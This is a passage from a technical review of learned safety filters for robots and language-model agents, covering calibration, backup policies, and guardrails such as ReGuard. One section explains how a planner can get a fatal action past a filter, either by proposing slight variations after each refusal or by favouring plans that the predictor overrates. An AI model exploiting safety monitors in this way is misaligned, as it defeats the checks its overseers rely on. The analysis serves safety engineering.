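On a real arm, the task was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded movements with each of four filters switched on. They used 20 failed and 20 successful recordings in each of three conditions, which makes 480 runs:

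- In familiar conditions, all four filters prevented many of the failures.
- When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, the plain latent filter and ACoFi prevented few failures. UNISafe and the new filter prevented many.
- When the camera images were ten steps old, or two-thirds of a second, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best.

Each condition had only 20 failed recordings, so "twice as many" means at most 20 against 10. The replays also followed a fixed series of movements, so they could not reproduce the stalling that UNISafe caused in simulation, where the planner reacted to each intervention.

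With the search, a full step took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters. This is still fast enough for the arm to make its 15 decisions per second.

### Hazards that the latent leaves out

Prediction error can reveal only mistakes about what the latent encodes. If the latent contains no information about an obstacle, the model can predict the next latent perfectly while the robot drives into the obstacle.

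*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, by Johannes Mootz, Mani Amani and Reza Akhavian, reports that Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy showed in 2025 that a latent safety filter fails when its latent lacks the information that safety depends on. The paper demonstrates the problem in a simulation where a planner pushes a ball through a maze towards a goal. The camera images show a block in the maze, but the world model's encoder learned only to help predict the ball's movement and left the block out of the latent.

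This was tested on 600 pairs of scenes. The ball, the goal and the proposed push are the same in both scenes of a pair, but the block is in a different place, so the push is safe in one scene and causes a collision in the other. A filter that used the planner's latent made the same decision in both scenes of every pair. It refused the push in 484 pairs and accepted it in the other 116, so it accepted a push that caused a collision in 19% of the pairs.

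Mootz, Amani and Akhavian tried two remedies. Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped little, and the filter then told the scenes apart in only 10% of pairs. Training a separate encoder on safety labels alone raised this to 86%. They calibrated all three filters to accept at most 2% of hazardous actions:

| Latent used by the filter | Accepted, of all hazards | Accepted, of hazards caused by the block |
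|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent | 1.8% | 15.3% |
| Latent trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% |

All three filters come close to the 2% target overall, but the first accepts almost one in six of the actions that lead to collisions caused by the block. Its overall rate is still close to the target because most of the other hazards are collisions with the walls, which it can predict from the ball's position and speed.

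A separate encoder is a sensible remedy when the images show the hazard, although the evidence for it comes from one maze and one world model. It can't help with a hazard that the camera doesn't show, such as a person behind a closed door. For such hazards, the filter would need another sensor or a record of earlier images.

### Scoring states or actions when the dynamics change

A critic can score the state that follows an action, or it can score the action directly. Scoring the next state requires a model to predict it, so an error in that model can lead to a wrong score. Ju, Peters and Arenz compared the two approaches on their simulated four-legged robot.

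The state-only critic relied on the simulator's standard settings to predict the next state. The state-action critic learned from what happened in training, where the robot's physical properties were varied, its actions were delayed and it was pushed. Both critics were trained on flat ground, then tested with stronger pushes and on uneven ground.

The robot succeeded more often with the state-action critic when it was pushed or walked on unfamiliar ground, but it did better with the state-only critic when random noise frequently changed its actions. Ju, Peters and Arenz explain that the state-action critic takes the action as an input, so noisy actions disturb it directly.

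In one run, the predicted safety of the next state fell to about 0.5, while the safety of the state the robot actually reached stayed near 1. The filter therefore made an unnecessary correction. Ju, Peters and Arenz point out that a prediction that is too high could hide a coming fall, but they show no example, so their evidence on false acceptance is indirect.

The paper also reports that the state-action critic rated 8% of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground and 17.6% on uneven ground. These figures suggest that unfamiliar ground roughly doubles the rate of false acceptance, but they may not be reliable, because the paper gives the critic's overall accuracy as about 60%, which is far too low to be consistent with them.

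A state-action critic can also be unreliable in conditions absent from its training data. ACoFi's critic scores actions directly, but it still failed to account for the slippery zone because no training drive included one. Training with varied grip might have helped, but the engineer would have had to think of slippery floors in advance.

### What a 2% miss rate guarantees

Conformal calibration gives a narrow guarantee. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian took one hazardous action from each of 598 recorded runs and ranked these actions by the filter's danger score. They set the threshold at the 11th-lowest score, so the filter refuses any action with that score or higher.

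If a new hazardous action comes from the same source as the other 598, it is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the combined ranking. The filter accepts it only if it ranks among the lowest 11, which has a probability of at most 11/599, or about 1.8%. The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, but a poor network typically refuses more safe actions.

The 2% is the share of hazardous actions that the filter accepts. The share of accepted actions that are hazardous can be lower or higher. In the maze recordings, 16.8% of actions were hazardous, and the filter with the separate encoder accepted about 84% of the safe ones, so only about 0.5% of the actions it accepted were hazardous. If a planner proposed hazardous actions half the time, that share would rise to about 2.3% with the same filter and miss rate.

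The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn, so the true miss rate for any one set may be higher. With 598 examples and this threshold, the chance that it is above 2% is about one in three. The guarantee also averages over kinds of hazard, so a filter can meet the target while missing 15% of the collisions with the block.

Most importantly, the new action must be exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that shuffling it in among them doesn't change their joint probability. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian calibrated their filters on random pushes and left it to future work to extend the guarantee to actions that a planner proposes.

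### How a planner finds the filter's mistakes

Suppose a planner generates 100 plans, of which 30 are fatal, and the filter wrongly accepts each fatal plan with a probability of 2%. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one fatal plan passes is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%.

How dangerous this is depends on how the planner chooses among accepted plans. If the filter accepts all 70 safe plans, it will also accept an average of 0.6 fatal ones. A planner that picks an accepted plan at random will pick a fatal one less than 1% of the time. But risky plans often have a higher predicted reward, for example because they cut a corner close to an obstacle. If every fatal plan has a higher predicted reward than every safe one, a planner that maximises predicted reward will pick a fatal plan whenever the filter accepts one, which is 45% of the time.

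The risk of accepting a fatal action also grows with repeated proposals. If the filter accepts 2% of fatal proposals, the probability that it accepts at least one out of 20 is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A planner could reach 20 quickly if it responds to each refusal with a slight variation of the same proposal.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because similar plans tend to get similar scores. In the example with 30 fatal plans, the probability that at least one passes could be anywhere from 2%, if the filter always accepts either all of them or none, to 60%, if it never accepts more than one. Shared errors make a false acceptance less likely in any one batch, but they can also recur across batches. A filter that can't detect the block will accept the same collision each time the planner proposes it.

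Ranking plans by predicted survival also favours plans that the predictor overrates. Suppose 100 plans are equally safe, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed. The plan with the highest score is then the one with the most favourable error, and on average its score will be too high by about 2.5 standard deviations of that error.

Berger and colleagues found a similar problem with predicted rewards. They let trained policies choose actions inside a world model, then carried out the same actions in the simulator. The model systematically predicted more reward than the robots earned, but its predictions were accurate when it received a new observation at every step. Berger and colleagues suggest that the model drifts towards familiar states, where the robot often performs well. Their experiment did not involve a safety critic, so it supports the concern about planners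 only by analogy.

The maze experiment combined a planner with calibrated filters. Without a filter, 37% of 150 runs ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. With the separate safety encoder, these figures fell to 6% and 1%. This 7% total could occur even if the 2% guarantee held, because at a 2% miss rate, three or four hazardous proposals per run would be enough to produce it. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian do not report the miss rate on the planner's own proposals, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the planner was finding actions that the filter wrongly accepted.

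The filter's miss rate is probably different for a planner's choices than for random pushes. Random pushes mostly produce collisions that are easy to predict, while a planner that steers around the walls may have a larger share of its accidents at the block. The filter on the planner's latent accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. If these hazards made up half of a planner's fatal proposals, and the filter missed them at the same rate, it would accept more than 7% of all fatal proposals.

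The filter can also invalidate the guarantee, because when it refuses an action, the backup policy takes the machine into states that may be missing from recordings made without a filter. Cao and Bansal mention this as a limitation of their calibration, and Huriot and colleagues point out that a critic trained on an unfiltered policy is likely to be wrong in some states that a filtered policy reaches.

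One remedy is to set a stricter limit on the miss rate for each plan. To keep the probability of accepting any of 30 fatal plans below 2%, an engineer can set that limit to 2%/30, or about 0.067%. This works even if the errors are not independent. But conformal calibration at level δ needs at least 1/δ − 1 hazardous examples, so the number required rises from 49 to 1,499, and the filter will refuse more safe plans. The limit still holds only if the fatal plans resemble the calibration examples.

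Using the planner's own proposals addresses the mismatch more directly. Ioannidis and colleagues' online filter learned from such proposals, and an engineer could also use them to calibrate the threshold. But a new threshold changes which actions the filter accepts, which affects the states the machine reaches and the actions the planner proposes next. The engineer would then have to collect new proposals and check the miss rate again.

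## Why does the filter refuse safe actions and stall the planner?

A false refusal rarely causes immediate damage, but enough of them can stop a machine from finishing its task. False refusals usually become more common when an engineer makes a filter stricter to reduce false acceptances.

Suppose the filter for the car at 12 m/s measures the distance to the wall with an error of up to 2 metres either way. The car needs 12 metres to stop. If the filter accepts any measured distance of at least 12 metres, it will sometimes accept a car that is only 10 metres away. To prevent this, it must require a measured distance of at least 14 metres, but then it refuses some cars that are almost 16 metres away. Moving the threshold makes one kind of mistake less common and the other more common, while a better measurement reduces both. With an error of up to half a metre, the filter could require 12.5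 metres and would never refuse a car 13 metres away.

The maze simulation in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, where a planner pushes a ball past a block, shows the same trade. The table gives the share of safe actions that each filter refused at different calibration levels:

| Permitted share of hazards accepted | Planner's latent | Latent trained with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
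|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19.5% | 19.6% | 11.4% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 42.7% | 20.5% |
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 64.3% | 28.0% |

The stricter limits that protect against a planner that proposes many actions therefore also make the filter refuse more safe actions, which can stall the planner. Cao and Bansal's filter reduces these refusals by tightening its limits only after poor predictions.

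### The overlap of a latent

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian measure how many refusals of safe actions are unavoidable because safe and hazardous situations share a latent. Recorded latents almost never match exactly, so the paper groups similar latents and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one hazardous action.

Suppose a record of 130 actions falls into four cells:

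| Cell | Safe actions | Hazardous actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |
| D | 10 | 20 |

Cells B, C and D contain all 30 hazards and 60 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 60%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all three cells to catch every hazard, so it must refuse at least 60% of the safe actions. It can accept every other cell, so it doesn't have to refuse more than that.

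The general proof is the same. If cell j contains aⱼ safe actions and bⱼ hazards, the filter must refuse every cell with bⱼ ≥ 1, so the share of safe actions it refuses is at least

overlap = (sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells).

Tolerating a few missed hazards can prevent many refusals. In the example, a filter that is allowed to miss one hazard in 30 can accept cell B, which cuts refusals from 60% to 30%.

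For the maze, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian divided the latents into 100 groups and the actions into nine. The overlap was 96% to 97% for the planner's latent, 94% to 96% for the latent trained with safety labels, and 44% to 46% for the separate safety encoder.

These figures depend on the size of the cells. With 200 groups of latents, the three overlaps fell to about 85%, 80% and 37%, and if every action had its own cell, they would all be zero. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing latents at the same resolution. It also doesn't limit a trained classifier, which can make different decisions within a cell. The classifier on the planner's latent refused 30% of safe actions, far fewer than a filter with one decision per cell would have to refuse at an overlap of 96%.

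### What refusals cost in the maze

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian then ran the same planner with each filter calibrated to accept at most 2% of hazards. The second and third columns below come from recorded random actions, and the others from the planner's runs.

| Filter | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached | Stopped short | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
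| None | – | – | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's latent | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Latent trained with safety labels | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

The figures for goals and stops cover the 109 runs in which the ball could reach the goal, while the collision figures cover all 150 runs. The separate encoder used a different classifier in the planner's runs, which refused 19.4% of safe recorded actions instead of 16.1%.

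The separate encoder was clearly the best at letting the planner work, but it also had the most collisions of the three filters, 7% in total compared with 4% and 1%. The other two may have had fewer collisions partly because they so often stopped the ball, which kept it from hitting anything.

The filter also didn't help the planner reach more goals. Without a filter, 28% of runs missed a reachable goal, all because of a collision. With the separate encoder, the total was still 28%, but only 6% of runs ended in a collision and the other 22% stopped short.

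A classifier can refuse many safe actions even when its latent contains the right information. As a baseline, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian trained the same small classifier on the exact positions and speeds of the ball and the block. It refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the classifier trained on the separate encoder's latent. They acknowledge that their figures compare the classifiers they trained, not the best possible ones. The results also come from only one simulated maze and one world model.

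### How a planner gets stuck

The backup policy in the maze only brakes. After a refusal, the ball comes to rest, and the planner replans from there. If it proposes nearly the same push, the filter refuses again.

The planner can stall even if every refusal is correct. Suppose a robot's goal lies behind a pillar and its planner proposes driving straight ahead. The filter correctly refuses, and the backup stops the robot. If nothing else moves, and the planner always makes the same proposal in the same state, the robot will stay there forever, even if there is a safe path around the pillar. The simulated arm that stalled under UNISafe likewise kept switching to its backup.

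Other stalls come from the way the filter uses its backup. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* points out that model predictive shielding accepts an action only if the backup could take over safely right after it. For example, a car at a level crossing might have braking as its only backup. If it starts to cross, it could soon be unable to stop without ending up on the tracks, so the filter refuses, even when no train is near and the car could drive across safely. The paper attributes the problem to fixing the moment of the switch in advance. A filter that also considered switching later could let the car cross, because braking would be safe again on the far side.

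The backup's response to a refusal can matter as much as the check itself. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared several responses using the same check and safety margin. A robot that retreated completed substantially more tasks than one that held still. Making the smallest possible correction left considerably more danger and did not measurably improve task success, because the object the robot carried could stay close to the hazard. But LatentCBF's small corrections worked well with the bag of sweets, so the best response seems to depend on the task.

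### Planning the recovery

A backup can also take the task into account. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, kept the check of ordinary model predictive shielding but changed what happens after a refusal. Their method, DMPS, searches for a short sequence of actions a₀, …, aₙ that maximises

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

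where the ordinary backup must be able to save the machine from every state in the sequence. R is the task reward. Q here is the task policy's estimate of later reward, not a safety score, and it allows a short search to take distant goals into account. The machine carries out the first action and then repeats the procedure. If the search finds no suitable sequence, the ordinary backup takes over.

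The difference is clearest in a simulation where the goal lies inside two rotating circular walls, each with a small gap. When the machine approached the first gap and triggered the shield, the ordinary backup pushed it back outside. In most runs with that backup, the machine still couldn't get past the first wall by the end of training. DMPS could instead look for a safe way through the gap, and the task policy learned from its recoveries.

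These are the results for a machine that can accelerate in any direction:

| Task | Interventions per run, ordinary shield | Interventions per run, DMPS | Reward, ordinary shield | Reward, DMPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rotating wall | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two rotating walls | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Two thick rotating walls | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Moving obstacles | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |

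Planning the recovery made a large difference where the ordinary shield kept intervening and little difference elsewhere. In many cases, the shield intervened more often as training went on, because the policy explored less and headed more directly for the goal, which took it into the obstacles.

Banerjee and colleagues report that, across all eight tasks with moving objects, DMPS averaged 24.7 interventions per run and the ordinary shield averaged 124.1. Their per-task results instead average 21.3 and 90.4, which fits the 76% reduction they report elsewhere in the paper.

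They also prove an upper bound on "recovery regret", the average reward lost by taking the recovery action instead of the best one. With unlimited search, the bound shrinks in proportion to γⁿ as the planning horizon n grows. The experiments used n = 5. If γ were 0.99, five steps would shrink the bound by only about 5%, so the case for such a short horizon depends on the test results.

DMPS requires a perfect model of a deterministic environment, and each planning step took 0.4 seconds on average in unoptimised code. If a learned viability predictor replaced the exact check, the search could also, like a planner, find actions that the predictor wrongly accepts.

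### SAFTER: learning to work with the filter

A planner that learns how the filter responds can avoid proposals that the filter would refuse. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) trained a navigation policy for a four-legged robot with a hand-written filter switched on throughout. The filter's backup stops the robot.

The robot measures the distance to its surroundings in 120 directions. The filter predicts the robot's position at 20 moments over the next four seconds if it starts to stop now. It then checks the clearance from every measured point at each moment, which makes 2,400 future margins. To combine these with the other safety margins c₁, c₂, …, the filter uses a smooth version of the minimum,

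−(1/κ) · log(e^(−κc₁) + e^(−κc₂) + …),

where κ controls how closely it follows the true minimum. This value is never above the smallest margin, so it can't hide a danger that the margins reveal. But it can be lower, which makes the filter slightly too strict. The filter can then calculate the smallest sufficient correction with a single formula.

Training also accounts for how changing the proposal would change the filtered action. If the filter is cancelling all movement towards an obstacle, proposing slightly less of that movement doesn't change the filtered action, but proposing a sideways movement does.

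Cinun and Hu trained the policy on five obstacle layouts and tested it on three new ones that differed increasingly from them. Each entry gives the percentages of runs that succeeded, ran out of time, and failed through a collision or fall:

| Version | Small change | Medium change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 34.2 / 0 / 65.8 | 20.8 / 0 / 79.2 | 17.4 / 0 / 82.6 |
| Filter without look-ahead | 69.0 / 0 / 31.0 | 48.4 / 0 / 51.6 | 33.8 / 0 / 66.2 |
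| SAFTER | 98.8 / 0 / 1.2 | 88.6 / 0 / 11.4 | 61.4 / 0 / 38.6 |
| SAFTER, no correction penalty | 95.6 / 4.2 / 0.2 | 94.4 / 3.8 / 1.8 | 76.2 / 3.2 / 20.6 |

SAFTER never timed out, so its remaining failures were crashes. During training, it normally penalises the policy whenever the filter corrects it. Without this penalty (last row), the robot timed out in 3% to 4% of runs but crashed much less often in the two harder layouts. Discouraging corrections can therefore prevent stalls but cause more crashes.

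The look-ahead seems to explain most of SAFTER's advantage over the simpler filter. A version that made the same predictions but calculated its corrections with a slower numerical method succeeded in 99.4%, 75.0% and 67.4% of runs in the three layouts, outperforming SAFTER in two of them.

Taking the filter into account during training mattered even more. When Cinun and Hu trained a policy as if the filter passed on every change in its proposals unaltered, success in the most changed layout fell from 61.4% to 6.2%, even though the filter was the same. On the training layouts, the properly trained policy still succeeded in 95.1% of runs with the filter off, compared with 99.7% with it on.

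On a real robot, SAFTER succeeded in 22 of 30 trials on one course and 23 of 30 on another. The best competing methods succeeded in 19 and 5. The difference on the first course could easily be chance, but the difference on the second is too large for that.

### Does filtering have to cost performance?

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, argue that it doesn't. They assume a perfect filter φ, which turns each proposed action a in state s into an action φ(s, a). Call an action safe if it is certain to keep the machine in the viability kernel. A perfect filter has two properties:

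- φ(s, a) is always a safe action.
- If a is already safe, φ(s, a) = a.

Their theorem has three parts. A machine that starts in the kernel never fails during training, whatever actions its policy selects. A learning method that is guaranteed to converge without the filter also converges with it. The best policy learned with the filter, when run with the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

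The extended version (2025) proves the third part by comparing two Bellman equations. If V is the value of a state, the best choice with the filter on is worth

max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)] },

where r is the reward and s′ is the state that follows the filtered action. As a runs through all actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones, so this equals the maximum over safe actions alone. The two equations are therefore the same and have the same solution.

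Suppose a car has three options, and the filter replaces every refused action with braking:

| Proposed action | Value without filter | Value with a perfect filter | Value if the filter also refuses steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 10, but may crash | 3 | 3 |
| Steer around the obstacle | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Brake | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With a perfect filter, a policy that learns from the results will choose steering and get 8, the best safe value. If the filter wrongly refuses steering, the policy gets only 3. But a planner that ignores the filter will keep proposing to drive on, so it gets 3 even if the filter is perfect.

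The theorem compares the filtered policy with the best policy that never fails, so the car still gives up the 10 it might have earned by taking the risk. The theorem also covers only the eventual result of training, not how long training takes. Training still converges only if the program explores enough with the filter on.

Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car with more than 40 sensor inputs. Both used a learned backup policy. One filter checked each action with a learned safety value, and the other simulated the action followed by the backup policy, as model predictive shielding does. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls. In the other, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a walled square.

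The simulation-based filter had no violations during training on either task in five runs. The filter with the learned value had some, though fewer than the two methods without a filter. Both filters matched or exceeded the final rewards of the unfiltered methods. On the circle task, the simulation-based filter reached a significantly higher reward than the learned one and learned faster than every other method. Oh and colleagues suggest that this filter kept the car from wasting training time on runs that would have ended at the wall.

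These results support the claim that a filter doesn't have to reduce rewards. However, the learned filter accepted some unsafe actions, and the simulation-based filter can refuse a safe action when its own backup couldn't save the car afterward but a different one could. The experiments measured violations and rewards but not false refusals, so they don't show how many safe actions a filter can refuse before rewards fall.

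The proof's argument also works under a weaker condition. A filter that lets only safe actions through does not reduce the planner's long-run performance if it accepts every action of one best safe policy, no matter how many other safe actions it refuses. The share of safe actions a filter refuses is therefore an imperfect guide to how much it reduces performance. In the maze, the separate encoder refused almost a fifth of safe random pushes, yet the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter.

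A learned filter may fail even this weaker condition. When a safe and a hazardous situation have the same latent representation, the filter has to either accept a fatal action or refuse a safe one, and the safe one may be the only way to the goal. Training the planner longer can't fix this, because the filter still doesn't receive the information that distinguishes the two situations.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) extends the theorem to games between two robots. If the filters are perfect and training is ideal, neither robot can do better by switching to another safe policy. The proof assumes that both robots commit to safe actions. In the paper's main test, two simulated four-legged robots each tried to cross the other's line first, and a robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. A policy trained and run with the same learned filter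 had the highest win rate against eight methods that trained safety and skill together. The learned filter only approximates a perfect one, so this result supports the training method but does not confirm the theorem's assumption.

All of these results depend on training the policy with the filter it will later use, so an engineer who adds a filter to a finished planner can't rely on them.

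## Does the method work for language-model agents?

A language-model agent here is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser, or that chooses a robot's next task. An engineer who wants to filter such an agent often has to take it as it is, because only the company that made the model can retrain it. Hand-written rules can already constrain these agents, as in the example of the robot and the coffee machine. Researchers have only recently tried to constrain them with learned predictions of an action's consequences.

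### State, action and failure in text

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) defines the parts of a safety filter for a language-model agent. The state is still the state of the world, such as a user's bank balance, and the failure set contains bad outcomes rather than forbidden sentences. The agent receives only a text description of the state, and the latent encodes the recent history of these descriptions and the agent's actions. An action is a sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes, which a program or a person turns into a change in the world.

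One of their test environments is an online shop. The cart is over budget, and the agent can remove only a few items before checkout. Failure means checking out with a total above $50. Suppose the cart holds items costing $40, $35, $20, $12, $10 and $5, and the agent has two removals left. The safety value is $50 minus the lowest total it can still reach:

| Situation | Cart total | Removals left | Lowest reachable total | Safety value |
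|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $122 | 2 | $47 | 3 |
| After removing the $40 item | $82 | 1 | $47 | 3 |
| After removing the $5 item | $117 | 1 | $77 | −27 |

Both removals lower the total, so a check of the total alone would count both as progress. But the second one makes failure unavoidable.

The backup policy is the hardest part of the method to adapt to language-model agents. A car can brake from most states and then remain stopped. Most guardrails for language models fall back on refusing to act, which in the shop leaves the cart over budget at checkout. A useful recovery has to fit the situation and be possible to carry out. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated household agent that proposed pouring water next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked this and recommended switching off the strip,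 but when the agent tried, the simulator had no way to do it. When the agent proposed pouring again, the guardrail estimated the risk at 0.45, below its limit of 0.7, and allowed it. The run failed both the safety check and the task.

### Success is not survival

An early system used learned estimates to choose among a language model's proposals, but it estimated success. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built SayCan, which controls a kitchen robot with a fixed set of skills. For each skill, it multiplies two numbers and picks the skill with the highest product:

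score = probability that the skill is a useful next step × probability that the robot can complete it now.

The language model scores each action, and a value function trained by reinforcement learning estimates the robot's chance of completing it. The two numbers are multiplied, and the robot takes the action with the highest product. For example, the language model might give "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If no sponge is in view, the chances of completing them might be 0.1 and 0.9. The products are then 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

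SayCan chose a correct plan for 84% of 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, compared with 67% without the value functions. The gain was largest, from 18% to 64%, on 11 instructions that tested whether the plan fitted the current state of the robot and the kitchen.

A survival estimate can rank actions in the opposite order from SayCan's estimate of success. If a robot is almost certain to succeed in pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip, SayCan's estimate for that action would be high. A survival estimate could rank standing still higher, because it may be perfectly safe even though it completes nothing.

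### Training a guardrail to recover

ReGuard, the guardrail built by Pandya and colleagues, predicts whether an agent can avoid failure and proposes actions for doing so. It is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model. A language model normally scores each possible next token by how likely it is. Pandya and colleagues retrained the model in simulators so that the score became the safety value of choosing that token. They used the discounted safety Bellman equation described earlier, with the margin taken from what happened in the simulated world. They applied the discount between actions rather than between tokens because the world changes only after a complete action.

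ReGuard uses the same scores for monitoring and for choosing the backup action. It follows the usual switching rule with a threshold of zero, and the backup is the action it scores as safest.

Language causes two difficulties that a steering wheel does not. The model can choose among 128,256 tokens, and most sequences of them are gibberish. Pandya and colleagues therefore let ReGuard choose only among the likeliest tokens, those that together hold 90% of the original model's probability. The usual remedy, a penalty for departing from the original model, would have shifted the scores, so that zero no longer separated viable states from doomed ones. When ReGuard has to write whole sentences, it draws each token according to

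original model's score + 38 × safety value.

The factor is large because the original scores are typically 20 to 30 and the safety values only 0.5 to 1.

### How well ReGuard drove

In the main test, ReGuard steers a simulated car past two obstacles. Every half second, it reads a text description of the car's surroundings and answers left, straight or right. Its training target also rewards reaching the end of the track, so it can drive alone. Pandya and colleagues compared it with other models in this role:

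| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that knows the car's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Language model trained to copy that policy | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Language model trained on another model's safety judgments | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, untrained | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came fairly close to the policy with perfect information, which suggests that a safety value can be learned from text. Its lead over GPT-5 and GPT-4o is less informative, because ReGuard had trained for 66 hours on the same course, with the obstacles in the same places. The model in the fourth row is a fairer comparison. It started from the same small language model but was trained on another model's judgment of each action instead of the actual outcome.

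ReGuard overestimated its own ability to recover. It had rated as safe 44% of the actions after which its recovery failed. Yet its judgments of which states were viable agreed almost perfectly with those of the policy that knew the true state. It had learned which states a very capable policy could recover from, but its own recovery was slightly less capable. Such a filter can intervene too late, as with the car whose predictor counts on swerving when its only backup is braking.

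Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter for other language models that drove the car. They compared it mainly with LlamaGuard, a guardrail that classifies actions as safe or unsafe but does not offer a recovery action. They trained a version of LlamaGuard to predict whether the next action would cause a failure.

Looking one step ahead is not enough here, just as a plain collision check was not enough for the car and the wall. By the earlier calculation for a car and a disc, a car on this course that is heading for the middle of an obstacle must start turning at least 8.4 metres from its edge. Suppose the car is 9 metres away and the agent proposes going straight for half a second, which takes it 5 metres closer. A one-step monitor accepts the proposal and raises the alarm only at the next check, when the car is 4 metres away and can no longer avoid the obstacle.

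ReGuard achieved the highest success rate with every driver. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because its refusals ended the simulation before the crash, and a filter in a real car can't end the drive that way. Giving LlamaGuard a good recovery policy barely helped because it flagged the danger too late. Even the model trained to copy the policy with perfect information, which reached the goal in 82% of runs on its own, could not rescue the car by then.

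### Shopping and advising a driver

The shopping results are much weaker evidence. ReGuard stayed within the budget for seven of eight starting carts, and so did GPT-4o without any training. The untrained version of ReGuard's model did so for five, and a difference of two carts could easily be due to chance.

In a third environment, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct steering direction, so it only had to find wording that the driver would follow. When it gave advice only if the driver's intended action looked unsafe, safe arrivals rose from 45% to 64%. With a second simulated driver, which did the opposite of the advice unless the advice sounded urgent, safe arrivals rose from 26% to 42%, and 57% of runs still failed. So a backup that can only advise another decision-maker can fail even when it recommends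 the right action.

All three environments were simulations with a precise measure of failure. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks for agents have no simulator that reliably measures harm, and that ReGuard handles only the failure it was trained to avoid. They give no formal guarantee.

### Predictions as advice and as a veto

Zhao and colleagues examine a different design that uses a general language model as the world model. Given the situation, the safety rules and the proposed action, the model predicts what will go wrong. It is not trained on task outcomes and has no backup policy of its own.

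The experiment compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent receives no predictions. In the second, it can ask for a prediction and decides how to use it. In the third, the guardrail automatically checks the agent's proposals and blocks those it rates as too risky, and the agent has to revise them. The comparison covers four acting models, although the abstract refers to seven policy models. Seven models served as predictors in a separate test on recordings.

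The two environments are HarnessAudit, which has digital office tasks with rules about tools, files and private information, and IS-Bench, which has simulated household tasks. Each entry below gives the result without predictions, with advice and with the veto. The first two result columns are scores out of 100, and the last is the percentage of runs in which the agent verifiably completed the task safely.

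| Acting model | Office: safety | Office: completion | Household: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

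The veto raised all four models' safety scores on the office tasks by 3 to 10 points, but task completion fell clearly for two of them. In the household tasks, only Gemini became safer with the veto, and GLM became less safe.

Some of these differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for a prediction in the household tasks, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower when it could ask. Only Gemini's gain of 12.6 points and GLM's loss of 7.1 under the veto are larger than that difference. In the office tasks, Zhao and colleagues report three baselines for Qwen without predictions, ranging from 76.8 to 78.8. Most of the veto's gains there are well above that 2-point spread, but Gemini's is only just above it.

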